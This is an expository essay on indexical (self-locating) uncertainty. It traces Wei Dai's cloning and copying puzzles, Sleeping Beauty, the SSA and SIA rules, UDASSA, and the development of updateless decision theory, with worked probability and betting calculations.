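# Indexical uncertainty and Wei Dai's puzzle of not knowing which copy you are

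## Waking up without knowing which copy you are

Indexical uncertainty, also called self-locating uncertainty, is uncertainty about where, when or who you are within a world, rather than about what the world contains. A complete description of the world would settle ordinary uncertainty, such as how a coin landed, but indexical uncertainty can remain. A hiker with a perfect map of a forest may still not know which of two identical clearings she is standing in, because the map doesn't show her position. The name comes from indexicals, words like "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on who says them, where and when.

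Most indexical uncertainty is easy to resolve. A lost hiker, for example, can walk until she finds a landmark. But two exact copies of one person who wake in identical rooms with identical memories can't resolve theirs this way, because whatever one notices, the other notices too. This raises the question of whether either copy can assign a probability to the statement "I am the original", which would be an indexical probability. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, uses terms from the philosopher David Lewis to distinguish indexical probabilities from ordinary ones. Ordinary probabilities range over possible worlds, while indexical probabilities range over "centred" worlds, which are possible worlds with one position marked as yours.

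Wei Dai returned to this problem for more than a decade, as the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows. He also wrote the Crypto++ encryption library and proposed b-money, an electronic currency that the bitcoin white paper later cited. In January 1998 he founded the everything-list, a mailing list for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. In *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (Dai 1998), he suggested as one of its topics which probability distribution to use for "the universe that I am in".

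### The cloning question of 1997

The first of Dai's copying cases is a few months older than the list. He posed it in September 1997, when he joined the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. An experimenter gives a volunteer a sleeping pill and then flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the experimenter makes an exact duplicate of the sleeper, places the original and the clone in separate identical rooms, and wakes both. If it lands tails, the original wakes alone in one of the rooms. Nobody who wakes can tell whether he is the original or a clone. Each must say how likely it is that he is a clone, and how likely it is that the coin landed heads. The experimenter then tells the original that he is not a clone, and asks him about the coin again.

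Dai thought that two sets of answers could be correct:

| | "I am a clone" | Heads, on waking | Heads, on learning "I am the original" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads stays at 1/2 on waking | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Heads rises to 2/3 on waking | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: copying related probability question*, argued that the subject should give heads a probability of 1/2 on waking, because the subject has learned nothing about the coin. If the coin landed heads, the subject is equally likely to be the original or the clone. The subject therefore gives 1/2 to "tails, and I am the original", 1/4 to "heads, and I am the original" and 1/4 to "heads, and I am the clone". When the experimenter rules out the clone, the remaining 1/2 and 1/4 are in the ratio two to one, so the probability of heads drops to 1/3.

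Dai's own analysis, posted the same day, runs in the opposite direction. He assumed that heads has probability 1/2 for someone who knows he is the original, and that someone who knows the coin landed heads is equally likely to be the original or the clone. Let H stand for heads and C for "I am a clone". The probability of "heads and original" is then both 1/2 × P(not C) and 1/2 × P(H), so P(not C) = P(H). The probability of "heads and clone" is both 1/2 × P(H) and P(C), because clones exist only on heads. Since P(C) and P(not C) add up to 1, 3/2 × P(H) = 1. This gives P(H) = 2/3 and P(C) = 1/3, with a probability of 1/3 for each of the three possible positions.

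So both men divide the probability of heads evenly between being the original and being the clone, and lower the probability of heads on learning that they are the original. They disagree only about when the fair coin's probability of 1/2 applies.

Dai justified applying it after the news with a comparison. Suppose an experimenter tells you that you are not a clone, and that while you slept a coin toss decided whether to boil a glass of water. Everyone would still give heads a probability of 1/2. Dai then replaced the boiled water with a brain scan stored in a computer, and then with a finished duplicate of you in another room. In each case the coin toss may have led to a rearrangement of matter you cannot see, and Dai saw no reason why the kind of rearrangement should affect the probability. Yudkowsky's second reply used a different comparison. He flips coin A, and if it lands heads he flips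 coin B. If B also lands heads, he gives you $20. You got no money, so the probability that A landed tails is 2/3. Yudkowsky argued that learning you are not a clone is likewise evidence about the coin if the toss could have made you one, but is no evidence about whether the water was boiled.

The $20 case is sound on its own, but applying it to the cloning experiment assumes the point in dispute. In the $20 case, one person either receives the money or doesn't. In the cloning experiment, the original wakes up as the original however the coin lands, and treating "which of them am I?" as a second coin toss that follows the first requires an extra assumption.

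Dai admitted that neither set of answers is comfortable. Under his own answers, an observer sees the subject give the probability of heads as 1/2 before falling asleep and 2/3 on waking, although nothing surprising has happened. Yudkowsky's answers run into trouble if copying leaves a small defect, so that the original can tell at once that he isn't a clone. The original then says 1/2 before sleep and 1/3 on waking, every time. Yudkowsky replied that the changes balance out, since any clone will be certain of heads. They do balance if one first averages the answers within each outcome. On tails, the only person awake says 1/3. On heads, the two people say 1/3 and 1, which average 2/3. The mean of 1/3 and 2/3 is 1/2.

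Dai, writing the next day, conceded that his justifications were "not terribly convincing" and added two more. The first is that an original who believes heads has probability 1/3 should accept a bet that loses him $3 on heads and wins him $1.50 on tails. But every run has exactly one original and the coin is fair, so the experimenter makes 75 cents a run on average. Dai also asks at what point the original should move to 1/3. If a perfect clone moves him to 1/3 and a glass of boiled water leaves him at 1/2, what about a clone that is 1% defective, or 10%, or one that the experimenter kills just after it wakes? The bet seems the stronger argument, because someone who holds on to 1/3 has to say that the original should bet at different odds from the ones he believes.

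An obvious way to settle the matter is to repeat the experiment and count, which Hal Finney, a fellow subscriber, tried first (1997). He traced the eight people who result from six tosses landing alternately heads and tails, and averaged the fractions each had seen in his own history. He got 1/4, 1/2 and 49/160, the last not far from 1/3. Then he noticed that rare runs of heads produce many people. Six heads in a row has a chance of only 1/64 but leaves 64 people who remember it. With that correction the count seemed to favour Dai, but Dai did not accept it as support. He pointed out that if the experimenter killed every clone at the end of each run, the long-run frequencies would change radically, while the probabilities at the moment of waking should not change at all.

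### Sleeping Beauty and the rules behind the answers

The Sleeping Beauty problem, which Neal cites from Adam Elga's 2000 paper, has the same structure and is better known. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her once, on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she already knew she would wake and so has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because she cannot tell the three possible wakings apart and only one of them follows heads.

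This becomes Dai's question if heads and tails are swapped and the clone replaces the Tuesday waking. Learning "I am the original" then corresponds to learning "today is Monday". The thirder gives 2/3 to the outcome with two wakings and lowers it to 1/2 on learning that it is Monday, which are the answers Dai prefers. The halfer gives that outcome 1/2 and, if she updates in the ordinary way, lowers it to 1/3 on learning that it is Monday, as Yudkowsky did. Neither calculation depends on the fact that Beauty is one person at two times while the cloned volunteer is two people at one time.

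These answers come from two rules of anthropic reasoning, the practice of drawing conclusions from the fact that you exist as an observer. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which Neal quotes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in your "reference class", the group you count yourself among. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you also treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. If the reference class is just the volunteer and his possible clone, SSA alone leaves the probability of heads at 1/2, split between the two people in the heads world. Adding SIA doubles the weight of heads, because the heads world has twice as many observers, and this raises the probability of heads to 2/3.

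Under SSA alone, the answer depends on the choice of reference class. Neal shows that SSA weights each hypothesis by its prior probability times the fraction of the reference class that shares your evidence. Adding SIA multiplies this weight by the size of the class, so the size cancels, leaving the prior times the number of observers who share your evidence. In the cloning case, suppose that the class also includes 1,000 bystanders. SSA alone now weights heads by 2/1002 and tails by 1/1001, and the probability of heads on waking rises from 1/2 to just under 2/3. It is hard to believe that bystanders elsewhere should have that effect on how likely someone in a sealed room thinks heads is.

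Bostrom and Dai argued over this in 1997. Returning to the cloning thread on 27 September, Bostrom called such bystanders "outsiders", held that their number matters, and described self-indication as very dubious. Dai replied that outsiders are a distraction because the subject never thinks he might be one, just as the number of red balls in an urn stops mattering once you have drawn a ball blindfolded and learned that it is not red. Dai had already noticed that his answers require something like self-indication. Bostrom wrote that it would be wonderful to believe in self-indication, because it would refute the Doomsday argument. That argument uses SSA to conclude that humanity will probably end early, on the grounds that being roughly the 60-billionth human is more likely if there will never be very many humans. But self-indication seemed to him to have the absurd consequence that, before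 knowing anything about the world, you would have to be certain that it contains infinitely many observers.

Bostrom later illustrated the difficulty with a story about a presumptuous philosopher, which Neal retells. Two cosmological theories are equally plausible, but the first predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the second only ten. A believer in SIA considers the first theory a trillion times more likely, and almost no experiment could change his mind. Neal finds the case for 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty conclusive. But he would drop both SSA and SIA and instead condition on the fact that someone with your exact memories exists, which usually gives the same results as assuming both.

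### Weighing observers by simplicity

Dai took the problem to the everything-list, where in February 1998 he posed a puzzle in which the subject sees how the coin lands *before* the copying. Christopher Maloney (1999) revived it in *Re: predictions*. If 100 people take part, about 50 see heads and a machine then duplicates each of those, which leaves 150 people, 100 of whom remember heads. That suggests a probability of 2/3 for heads. Yet each subject had an even chance of seeing heads and was sure to go on remembering what she saw, which suggests 1/2. Finney responded by considering a bet in which you win $10 on heads and pay $15 on tails. At 2/3 this is a good bet if every copy collects $10 after the duplication, but a bad one if you collect before it, because the machine does not copy money and the two of you must share. A kiss worth $10 to you would keep its full value for both copies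 even if you received it before the duplication, since both would remember it. Maloney was not persuaded, because he expected to end up as only one of those people and did not see why a copy's $10 should matter to him.

By March 1998 Dai had asked whether probability has "any meaning outside the context of decision theory", and he thought the answer was no. Finney (1998) quotes his message in *Re: probability and decision theory*, and suggested that probability might work badly in the copying paradoxes but well everywhere else. A month later, in a passage that Bostrom (1998) answers in another *Re: predictions*, Dai raised a problem about decisions too. If every possible universe exists, he asked, what are the effects of a decision, given that there is no larger reality in which you decided otherwise?

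He still made one serious attempt to find the right indexical probabilities. Dai (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, remarked that counting copies fails if there are infinitely many observers, because no probability distribution gives equal weight to each of infinitely many cases. Some observers must then have more weight than others, and in January 1999 he proposed weighting them by algorithmic simplicity. Finney (1999), in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, explains the idea with a trivial program that counts upwards forever. Its output eventually contains every possible pattern, including one that matches your mind, but pointing to where that pattern occurs takes an enormous amount of information. Under Dai's proposal, the weight falls as more information is needed to create a mind and locate it. The counting program therefore contributes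 almost nothing, while a universe with simple laws and an observer who is easy to find in it contributes far more.

Finney adopted the view and later named it UD+ASSA, or UDASSA. UD is the "universal distribution", which weights each pattern by the chance that a general-purpose computer prints it when running a random program. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* gives that weight as roughly 1/2^n, where n is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the pattern, so each extra bit halves the weight. ASSA is the "absolute self-selection assumption", under which you treat your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments. UDASSA uses the UD weights for that draw.

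UDASSA can handle infinities, but it does not obviously settle the 1997 question. A wiki page titled *UDASSA* applies it to Sleeping Beauty. If the programs that specify the three wakings are equally long, heads gets 1/3. If one bit specifies the coin's outcome and tails needs a second bit to specify the day, the heads waking gets 1/2 and each tails waking gets 1/4. These are also Yudkowsky's weights for the cloning case. The old disagreement is now about program lengths, which nobody knows how to measure.

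Dai did not expect the weights to help much in forming new beliefs. He thought they might help to explain why you are a human and not a bug-eyed alien, much as the make-up of a deck explains the hand you hold. But once you have seen your cards, you can't conclude anything further from the deck (1999). In February 2001 he started a thread titled "no need for anthropic reasoning".

In September 2007, Dai explained why he had left UDASSA in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai, 2007). He imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and will support your family if you guess correctly whether a ten-sided die landed on 0. If it did, the scientist makes 90 more copies of you before you answer. All the copies run identically, so they must give the same answer. Across the ten equally likely results there are 100 of you, 91 of them in the world where the die shows 0, so the self-selection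 assumption gives that world a probability of 0.91. Yet Dai would say "not 0", because that answer gets your family the money in nine cases out of ten and the number of copies doesn't affect the outcome he cares about. When Finney remarked that even people who accept the 0.91 would ignore it in making the choice, Dai asked why anyone should bother to compute it. Another member of the list, Stathis Papaioannou, objected that the scientist copies you but not your family, and that a selfish reward would change the problem. The objection is fair. The example shows that a decider can do without indexical probabilities when the prize goes to other people, but it leaves open what to do when each copy wants something for himself.

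Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, raised two problems with the universal distribution. Defining it requires choosing a general-purpose computer, and there are infinitely many, with no evident reason to prefer one. It also gives no weight to worlds that no computer could simulate, though we can't rule such worlds out. But if you are not a random draw from anything, he argued, you need no objective set of weights to draw from. The remaining weights attach to outcomes and can simply express how much you care about each.

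Two years later that thought had developed into updateless decision theory, which does not use indexical probabilities at all. In 2009, Dai recalled spending much of the early part of those twelve years trying to make these probabilities work. He wrote that he had eventually given up and decided they should play no role in a decision theory for agents who can copy and merge themselves, though he allowed that someone new to the problem might find something he had overlooked.

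## Choices that copies make together: prizes, pleasures and vaccines

In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, which opens the February 2001 thread, Dai (2001) called the choice of reference class a serious problem and described an oracle that never has to make that choice. The oracle is not sentient, so most definitions of the reference class exclude it. Its builders want it to serve some goal, such as social welfare, by answering the questions people send. It first simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance of itself that is about to answer the current question. For each possible answer, it then estimates what would follow across all the worlds if every instance gave that answer. It gives the answer with the best result.

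Dai argued that people can decide the same way. When you face a bet on a coin, you know that there are worlds with heads and worlds with tails, and indistinguishable copies of you in both. You can ask what happens if all of them choose alike, without asking how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Finney's bet, which wins $10 on heads and loses $15 on tails, can be settled this way without using a probability of being the clone. If every copy collects, the two people in the heads world win $20 between them, and accepting gains $2.50 on average. If the bet pays only once, accepting loses $2.50 on average.

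Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, objected that such a probability is reintroduced by "measure", the weight that a world or a thought carries in the whole collection. The oracle looks only for instances with significant measure. To bet on the coin, he said, you must know whether thoughts of the type "I saw heads" or "I saw tails" have more measure. Dividing the measure of either type by the total gives what he called an effective probability. He also thought that any reasonable goal would depend on the measure of conscious thoughts, so the oracle's builders would have to know how to identify and measure them.

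Dai replied that a goal can concern any property of the whole structure of computation, and that a goal is unreasonable only if it is ill-defined, self-defeating or contradictory. You might care less about thoughts in an emulated world than about thoughts at your own level of reality, and no function of the measure of conscious thoughts could express that preference. Mallah is right that some weights remain, since the $2.50 depends on counting heads worlds and tails worlds equally. But Dai's method doesn't need to divide the weight of the heads world between the two people in it.

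### Two pleasures and the millionth bit of pi

The value of repeated experiences may not add up the way dollars do. In June 2002 Dai and Finney were discussing whether it matters if someone's life runs a second time, identically. Dai had concluded that it is a matter of taste. Suppose you would pay a million dollars for one re-run of your life so far. If you already held a coupon for a billion re-runs, would you pay another million for one more? If not, he asked, why must the second run be worth as much as the first, or anything at all? Finney asked whether it is better to have one very pleasant experience twice, identically, or to have it once along with a different, slightly less pleasant one. He didn't know.

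Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, argued that SSA wrongly settles this question. In his experiment, a copy of you called A1 learns that the experimenter will copy it into A2, B1 and B2 and run all four on separate, identical computers. The experimenter shows A1 and A2 the millionth binary digit of pi, and shows B1 and B2 the opposite digit. Nobody knows what the millionth digit is, and each copy must guess it. A copy that guesses wrong stops running at once. A correct guess earns A1, B1 or B2 the very pleasant experience E1, and earns A2 the slightly less pleasant E2. Any copies still running stop when the experiment ends.

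Before the copying, A1 has to settle on a strategy, and there are two to consider:

| Strategy | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the digit you see | E1 | E2 | stops | stops |
| Guess the opposite digit | stops | stops | E1 | E1 |

Under SSA, you have a 1/4 probability of being each copy. The expected utility of a guess is the sum of the utilities U of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Guessing the digit you see is worth U(E1)/4 + U(E2)/4. Guessing the opposite is worth U(E1)/4 + U(E1)/4, or U(E1)/2, which is always higher because E1 is the better experience. By this calculation, someone who would rather have two different experiences among his copies than two identical ones is irrational.

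Dai proposed that you instead consider yourself to be all four copies at once. Whatever the digit is, the first strategy produces the pair {E1, E2} and the second produces {E1, E1}. You should choose the pair you prefer, which may not be {E1, E1} even if you prefer E1 to E2. Someone who likes cake better than soup can still want soup and cake rather than two cakes. Dai concluded that SSA is only an approximation, useful when the value of a pair is close to the sum of the values of its members.

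### A television and a stereo

On 27 June, two weeks after the pi experiment, Dai withdrew the claim that SSA is incorrect and said he had probably misused it. In July, Dai (2002) explained in *SSA and game theory* that the copies' choices interact, so he should have treated them as players in a game, even though they have the same preferences.

In his simpler example, A and B are copies of a person, S, and choose prizes for S. Each picks option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy he is. A's choice gets S a good television (option 1) or a worse one (option 2). B's choice gets S a stereo (option 1) or a good television (option 2). If S could have only one prize, he would prefer the good television, then the worse television, then the stereo. But he would rather have a television and a stereo than two televisions.

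Dai gave no figures, but suppose that the good television alone is worth 10 to S, the worse one 8 and the stereo 6. If you give yourself a probability of 1/2 of being each copy and look only at the prize your own choice brings, option 1 is worth (10 + 6)/2 = 8 and option 2 is worth (8 + 10)/2 = 9. So you pick option 2, and S ends up with two televisions. Suppose that the pairs of prizes have these values:

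| | B picks 1 (stereo) | B picks 2 (good television) |
|---|---|---|
| A picks 1 (good television) | 16 | 12 |
| A picks 2 (worse television) | 14 | 11 |

The game-theoretic analysis uses this table. Suppose you expect the other copy to pick option 1. If you do the same, S gets 16. If you pick option 2, S gets 14 if you are A and 12 if you are B, which averages 13. You therefore have no reason to depart from option 1, and both picking it is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices that no player would want to change alone. Both picking option 2 is not an equilibrium, because it yields 11 and switching alone would average 13. (Dai twice wrote "option 2" where his own inequalities support option 1.)

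With other values, both copies picking option 2 can also be an equilibrium. If a worse television with a stereo is worth only 9, the average when one copy alone switches from option 2 is 10.5, less than the 11 when neither switches. Dai answered that the copies can agree beforehand on the better equilibrium, or simply both see that it is better.

So SSA no longer leads to the bad choice once it is combined with game theory. But the probability of 1/2 affects the new calculation only if you and your copy pick different options. If you both pick option 1, the result is half of 16 plus half of 16, which is 16. Finney doubted that the copies could choose differently. If A and B run the same deterministic program, with their random number generators in the same state, they must make the same choice. Only two outcomes are then possible, worth 16 and 11, and you can compare them without using the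 probability.

Considering yourself to be both copies works when they want the same thing, but Dai kept the game theory because he thought this approach gave the wrong answer when their interests conflict, as in a prisoner's dilemma between players who have forgotten who they are. Finney also asked why A and B should care what S wins at all. The example depends on the assumption that they do.

Finney's mirror also raises the question of whether copies can make use of the fact that they decide alike. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes, while evidential decision theory judges it by what you should expect given that you do it. The *anthropic decision theory tech report* from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute points out that the two theories differ on this question. SSA and SIA supply probabilities but do not settle it, and it also caused problems for Dai's best-known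 example.

### Three vaccine buttons

Dai (2009) connected the problem to the foundations of expected utility in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong that June. The Axiom of Independence is one of the four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule of maximising expected utility. Under the axiom, you prefer X to Y if and only if you prefer "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z". If you'd rather win a bicycle than a kayak when a coin lands heads, that preference shouldn't depend on whether tails wins you an umbrella or a hat, because only one side of the coin comes up and you never get the heads prize and the tails prize together.

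This reasoning fails when p is the chance of being at one place in the world rather than another, because then both outcomes of the "gamble" happen. Dai illustrates this with a game in which someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works.

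Suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works and you have no idea which. If you both press A, the chance that someone is immune is 1/2, and the same is true for B. If you both press C, you get different vaccines, so one of you is certainly immune. You are therefore indifferent between A and B but strictly prefer C.

Now treat C as a gamble in which you get vaccine A with probability p, the chance that you are the original, and vaccine B otherwise. Since you are indifferent between the vaccines, by the axiom, replacing vaccine A with vaccine B makes the gamble no better or worse. You would then get vaccine B for certain, so C should be as good as B whatever p is, but you strictly prefer C.

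Dai gave another version in the comments, which applies the axiom twice, once with vaccine A as the shared part and once with vaccine B. The axiom then implies that you should prefer "A for both" to "B for the original, A for the clone" if and only if you prefer "A for the original, B for the clone" to "B for both". But you have the second preference and not the first. One reader objected that this assumes you prefer vaccine A to vaccine B, but the argument holds whichever vaccine you prefer. Under the axiom, each of the two preferences is equivalent to preferring A to B, so you must have both or neither.

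One objection is that the gamble misdescribes the outcomes, because you care which vaccine your copy gets as well as which one you get. Dai had considered this, and his argument is a dilemma. If the consequences are local, such as "I get vaccine A", they have no fixed utility, because you want B if your copy has A, and A if your copy has B. If the consequences are global, such as "we both get vaccine A", they have fixed utilities, but they are the same in either room, so the probability of being in one room or the other plays no role in the decision.

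Several readers wanted to keep the standard theory by including your position in the description of the world, so that "I am the original" and "I am the clone" become two different states. This works, but you don't need p, the probability that you are the original, to evaluate C. Pressing C guarantees in both states that one of you is immune. If this outcome has utility 1, the expected utility of C is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1, which is 1 for every value of p.

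In 2024 a reader argued in the same thread that preferring C doesn't violate Independence. Pressing A and pressing B each leave you and your copy with the same vaccine, so "I get one vaccine and my copy gets the other" is not a mixture of their outcomes. Dai agreed that this holds under a theory like evidential decision theory, where your pressing C is strong evidence that your copy presses it too. He thought he had been assuming causal decision theory in 2009, which would count only the effect of your own press, that you get one vaccine or the other. This part of the post now looked to him more like an argument against causal decision theory than one against Independence.

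The reader suspected that a causal decider would also favour C, and Dai found the matter confusing, but a short calculation supports the reader. Suppose you are equally likely to be the original or the clone, and that, whatever you do, your copy presses C with probability r and otherwise picks A or B at random. If you press C, the probability that you end up with different vaccines is (1 + r)/2. If you press A or B, it is 1/2. So a causal decider who cares about what happens in both rooms prefers C as long as there is any chance that the copy presses it. The violation of the axiom came from describing the outcome as "I get vaccine A", which causal decision theory doesn't require.

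Dai's dilemma about the location probability survives, as does a second kind of case, in which the choices interact physically. A commenter gave an example in 2009. You enter a room twice, with your memory erased in between, and press one of two buttons each time. Button X pays $100 with probability p on every visit. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability, but only once in total. Since you can't tell the visits apart, you press the same button both times. X then pays $200p on average, and Y pays $150 × (1 − (1 − p)²). When p is 0.5, X averages $100 and Y averages $112.50. When p is 0.9, X averages $180 and Y only $148.50. Y is the better button when p is below 2/3 and X is better when p is above it, even though you always prefer $150 to $100.

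The commenter's explanation was that Y's true chance of paying is p × (1 − p/2) rather than p, because you may be on your second visit with the money already gone. Once you use the true chances, the axiom applies again. But p/2 is right only if you also press Y on the other visit. You can't work out the odds at one visit until you know what you do at both, which is the interaction Dai had described.

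Another reader asked whether amnesia, rather than indexical uncertainty, might be causing the puzzle. The reply was that amnesia is just a convenient way to put you in the same state of mind twice, and that a second person who doesn't know whether he goes first would serve as well. The vaccine game needs no amnesia, because both people wake with all their memories and each presses a button once. One commenter removed the copying too. In his version, two test subjects sit in separate rooms, each with buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number", and both win $100 if their buttons give different numbers. He saw nothing puzzling in this. Dai replied that the puzzle had disappeared because game theory allows for interaction between players, and that the solution doesn't involve the probability of being in room 1.

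People disagree about whether a rational agent may ever violate Independence. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a LessWrong post, builds on Peter Hammond's 1988 result that you must satisfy the axiom if you always carry out your plans and also judge each choice only by what is still possible at that point. The post favors giving up the second condition. Someone who picks the best overall plan and sticks to it can violate the axiom without accepting a series of trades that leaves him poorer for nothing. A critic in the comments replied that this person must sometimes act against his own preferences at the moment of choice, or else change them. The vaccine game avoids that difficulty, because you learn nothing from waking up in one of the rooms that would make you regret a plan to press C.

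The same post warns that if the description of an outcome can include any feeling or circumstance, no pattern of choices could violate the axiom. This is a fair objection to explaining away every odd choice by an unobserved feeling of disappointment. It is weaker against the redescription in the vaccine game, where the stated goal already concerns both people.

### One decision for every copy

In a comment on the 2026 post, Dai wrote that updateless decision theory came partly from asking what happens without Independence. He credited Vladimir Nesov, who had replied to the 2009 post that the trouble extends beyond indexical uncertainty. Suppose a coin decides whether agent A or agent B will exist. Whichever exists can produce either 1 unit of what it values or 3 units of what the other would have valued. Before the toss, each can expect 1/2 a unit if both would serve themselves, or 3/2 units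 if both would serve each other. Nesov thought that agents who could predict each other well enough should accept this trade, even though they never exist in the same world. Others in the thread objected that B gains nothing in a world that doesn't contain B, or that Nesov had just restated the prisoner's dilemma without giving the players a reason to cooperate. Nesov answered the first objection by saying that people care about what happens after their deaths.

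When Dai asked what sort of decision theory could handle such cases, Nesov suggested evaluating whole strategies instead of single actions, treating each action as part of one global decision. An agent who doesn't know where he is can't choose the best action for each place, so he must choose one action for every place he might be. Indexical uncertainty therefore constrains strategies, which must prescribe the same action in situations the agent can't tell apart.

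In the vaccine game, the original and the clone each have three buttons, so there are nine possible combinations. If the original pressed A and the clone pressed B, the result would be as good as both pressing C, but neither knows which of the two they are. Nesov's constraint rules out every combination in which they press different buttons, including that one. The best of the three that remain is for both to press C.

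## How updateless decision theory handles the puzzles

Two months after the vaccine post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, August 2009) proposed a general procedure for making one decision on behalf of every copy, which later became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. Dai asks you to imagine that you are a program with source code S. The program receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all your memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y, your decision. Two copies of you with the same memories are then two runs of S on the same X.

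Dai treats the world as a program too, one that runs S as a subroutine once for each copy of you in it. Since you don't know which world is yours, S includes a list of world programs P1, P2, P3, ... and a utility function over the ways they might all run. If what you want in one world doesn't depend on what happens in the others, the utility function reduces to a fixed weight for each program and a utility for each way that program could run.

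When S receives X, it works out, for each possible output Y, how P1, P2 and the rest would run if S returned Y everywhere it receives X. It multiplies the utility of each result by that program's weight, adds the products, and returns the Y with the highest total. Working out how the programs would run can involve hard mathematics, for example when a world contains a differently written program that always gives the same output as S. Dai assigned this work to a "mathematical intuition" that puts probabilities on the possible executions, and he called how to build one an open problem.

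The theory is "updateless" because the weights stay the same whatever the input. An ordinary Bayesian who observes X sets the probability of every world that conflicts with X to zero and rescales the rest. S can skip this step because a world where nothing depends on S's output for X adds the same amount to the total for every option. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S receives the colours drawn so far and must give a probability that the next ball is red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. After one red ball, the best output is 4/9, as it is for a Bayesian, because S receives that input only in the worlds where the first ball is red.

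In the vaccine game, the world program runs S twice on the same input, once for the original and once for the clone. Returning A or B leaves someone immune in half of the weighted worlds, while returning C leaves someone immune in all of them, so S returns C.

### Two copies who must answer differently

In February 2010, Dai found a case that the procedure gets wrong. Someone copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and picks option A or option B without talking to the other. Each copy gets $10 if their picks differ and nothing if they match.

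Suppose you are copy 1. To evaluate A, S has to work out what returning A on input 1 implies about its output on input 2. If it implies that copy 2 also picks A, then by symmetry picking B implies that copy 2 picks B, and both options are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 picks B, then by symmetry picking B implies that copy 2 picks A. Both options are then worth $10, so S might as well return A. But the run on input 2 goes through the same steps and also returns A, so neither copy gets any money.

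Dai's repair, UDT1.1, chooses a policy, which is a rule that gives an output for every possible input. S first ignores its input and compares four policies: A for both numbers, B for both, A for 1 and B for 2, or B for 1 and A for 2. The last two each earn $10 per copy. S picks one of them using a fixed tie-break and only then looks up its own number. The calculation doesn't use the number, so both copies choose the same policy, which gives them different answers. McAllister points out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that S can work out the best policy once, remember it, and never calculate another expected utility.

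Some readers thought the case was easy. One noticed that A naturally goes with 1 and B with 2, and trusted his copy to notice it too. Dai answered that the question was whether a general procedure would find the solution, not whether a clever person could. Another reader showed that the original procedure also wins the money if its mathematical intuition already treats A as the winning output for 1 and B for 2, but then the choice is built into the intuition when the procedure should have made it.

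The repair works for copies that run the same code and have the same preferences. Two different programs that each see a spade or a club might order the suits differently, and so break the tie differently. Dai had hoped that different agents could reach a fair bargain just by reasoning about how their decisions correlate. He came to doubt this because such reasoning had failed even between two copies of one agent.

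### A ticket for Sleeping Beauty

Sleeping Beauty comes first in Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), followed by "indexical uncertainty in general". UDT does not answer the usual question, which is how probable heads is when she wakes. It needs a decision to work on. Suppose that at every waking someone offers Beauty a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She has the same input each time, so she either buys at every waking or never buys. If the price is x dollars and every ticket counts, she loses x on heads and gains 1 − x twice on tails:

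½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

This is positive when x is below 2/3, so she should pay up to about 67 cents. If the seller charges for and honours only one ticket per experiment, she gains 1 − x only once on tails, so the total is ½ − x and she should pay up to 50 cents.

These prices match the probabilities that thirders and halfers give to tails. But both calculations give heads and tails a weight of 1/2 each, and neither uses a probability for "today is Monday". The price changes because the number of tickets changes, as it did with Finney's $10 bet. *Subjective anticipation as a decision process* (2011), a LessWrong post, points out that people agree far more about what Beauty should do than about which probabilities she should use.

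The price Beauty will pay also depends on how she values her other wakings. Armstrong (2017) showed this with a £1 coupon in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, and he describes his theory as the anthropic version of UDT. If Beauty gives her winnings to a cause, or adds up the wellbeing of all her wakings, she pays up to £2/3. If she cares about their average wellbeing, she pays only up to £1/2, because buying the coupon for £x and gaining £(1 − x) at each of two wakings is still an average gain of £(1 − x). A selfish Beauty might pay either price, depending on what selfishness means for someone with copies.

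Now suppose that the Beauty who cares about averages also cares about 1,000 other people. Buying raises the average by 2(1 − x)/1002 on tails and lowers it by x/1001 on heads, so the most she should pay rises to just under £2/3. Bystanders had the same effect on probabilities under SSA, where it was puzzling. Their effect on an average is easy to explain, because in a large population a gain to each of two people moves the average about twice as far as the same gain to one person.

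Armstrong also warns that Beauty's choices don't reveal her probabilities. If she uses SIA and causal decision theory, she gives tails a probability of 2/3, judges each ticket on its own, and pays up to 2/3 of a dollar. If she uses SSA and evidential decision theory, she gives tails only 1/2, but reasons that buying now means buying at the other waking too, so she counts the tails payoff twice and again pays up to 2/3 of a dollar. If she combines SIA with evidential decision theory, she counts the second waking twice, in the probability and in the payoff. She then accepts any price x for which (2/3) × 2(1 − x) is greater than x/3, or any price below 80 cents. At 75 cents she would buy and lose an average of 12.5 cents per experiment.

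Armstrong extends the theory to agents at different wakings who are not exactly alike. Suppose each agent has an even chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5 pence more. At prices below £2/3, or more than 5 pence above £2/3, the agents will make the same decision if both believe they will. Armstrong's agents look for such "self-confirming" links between their decisions and act on them.

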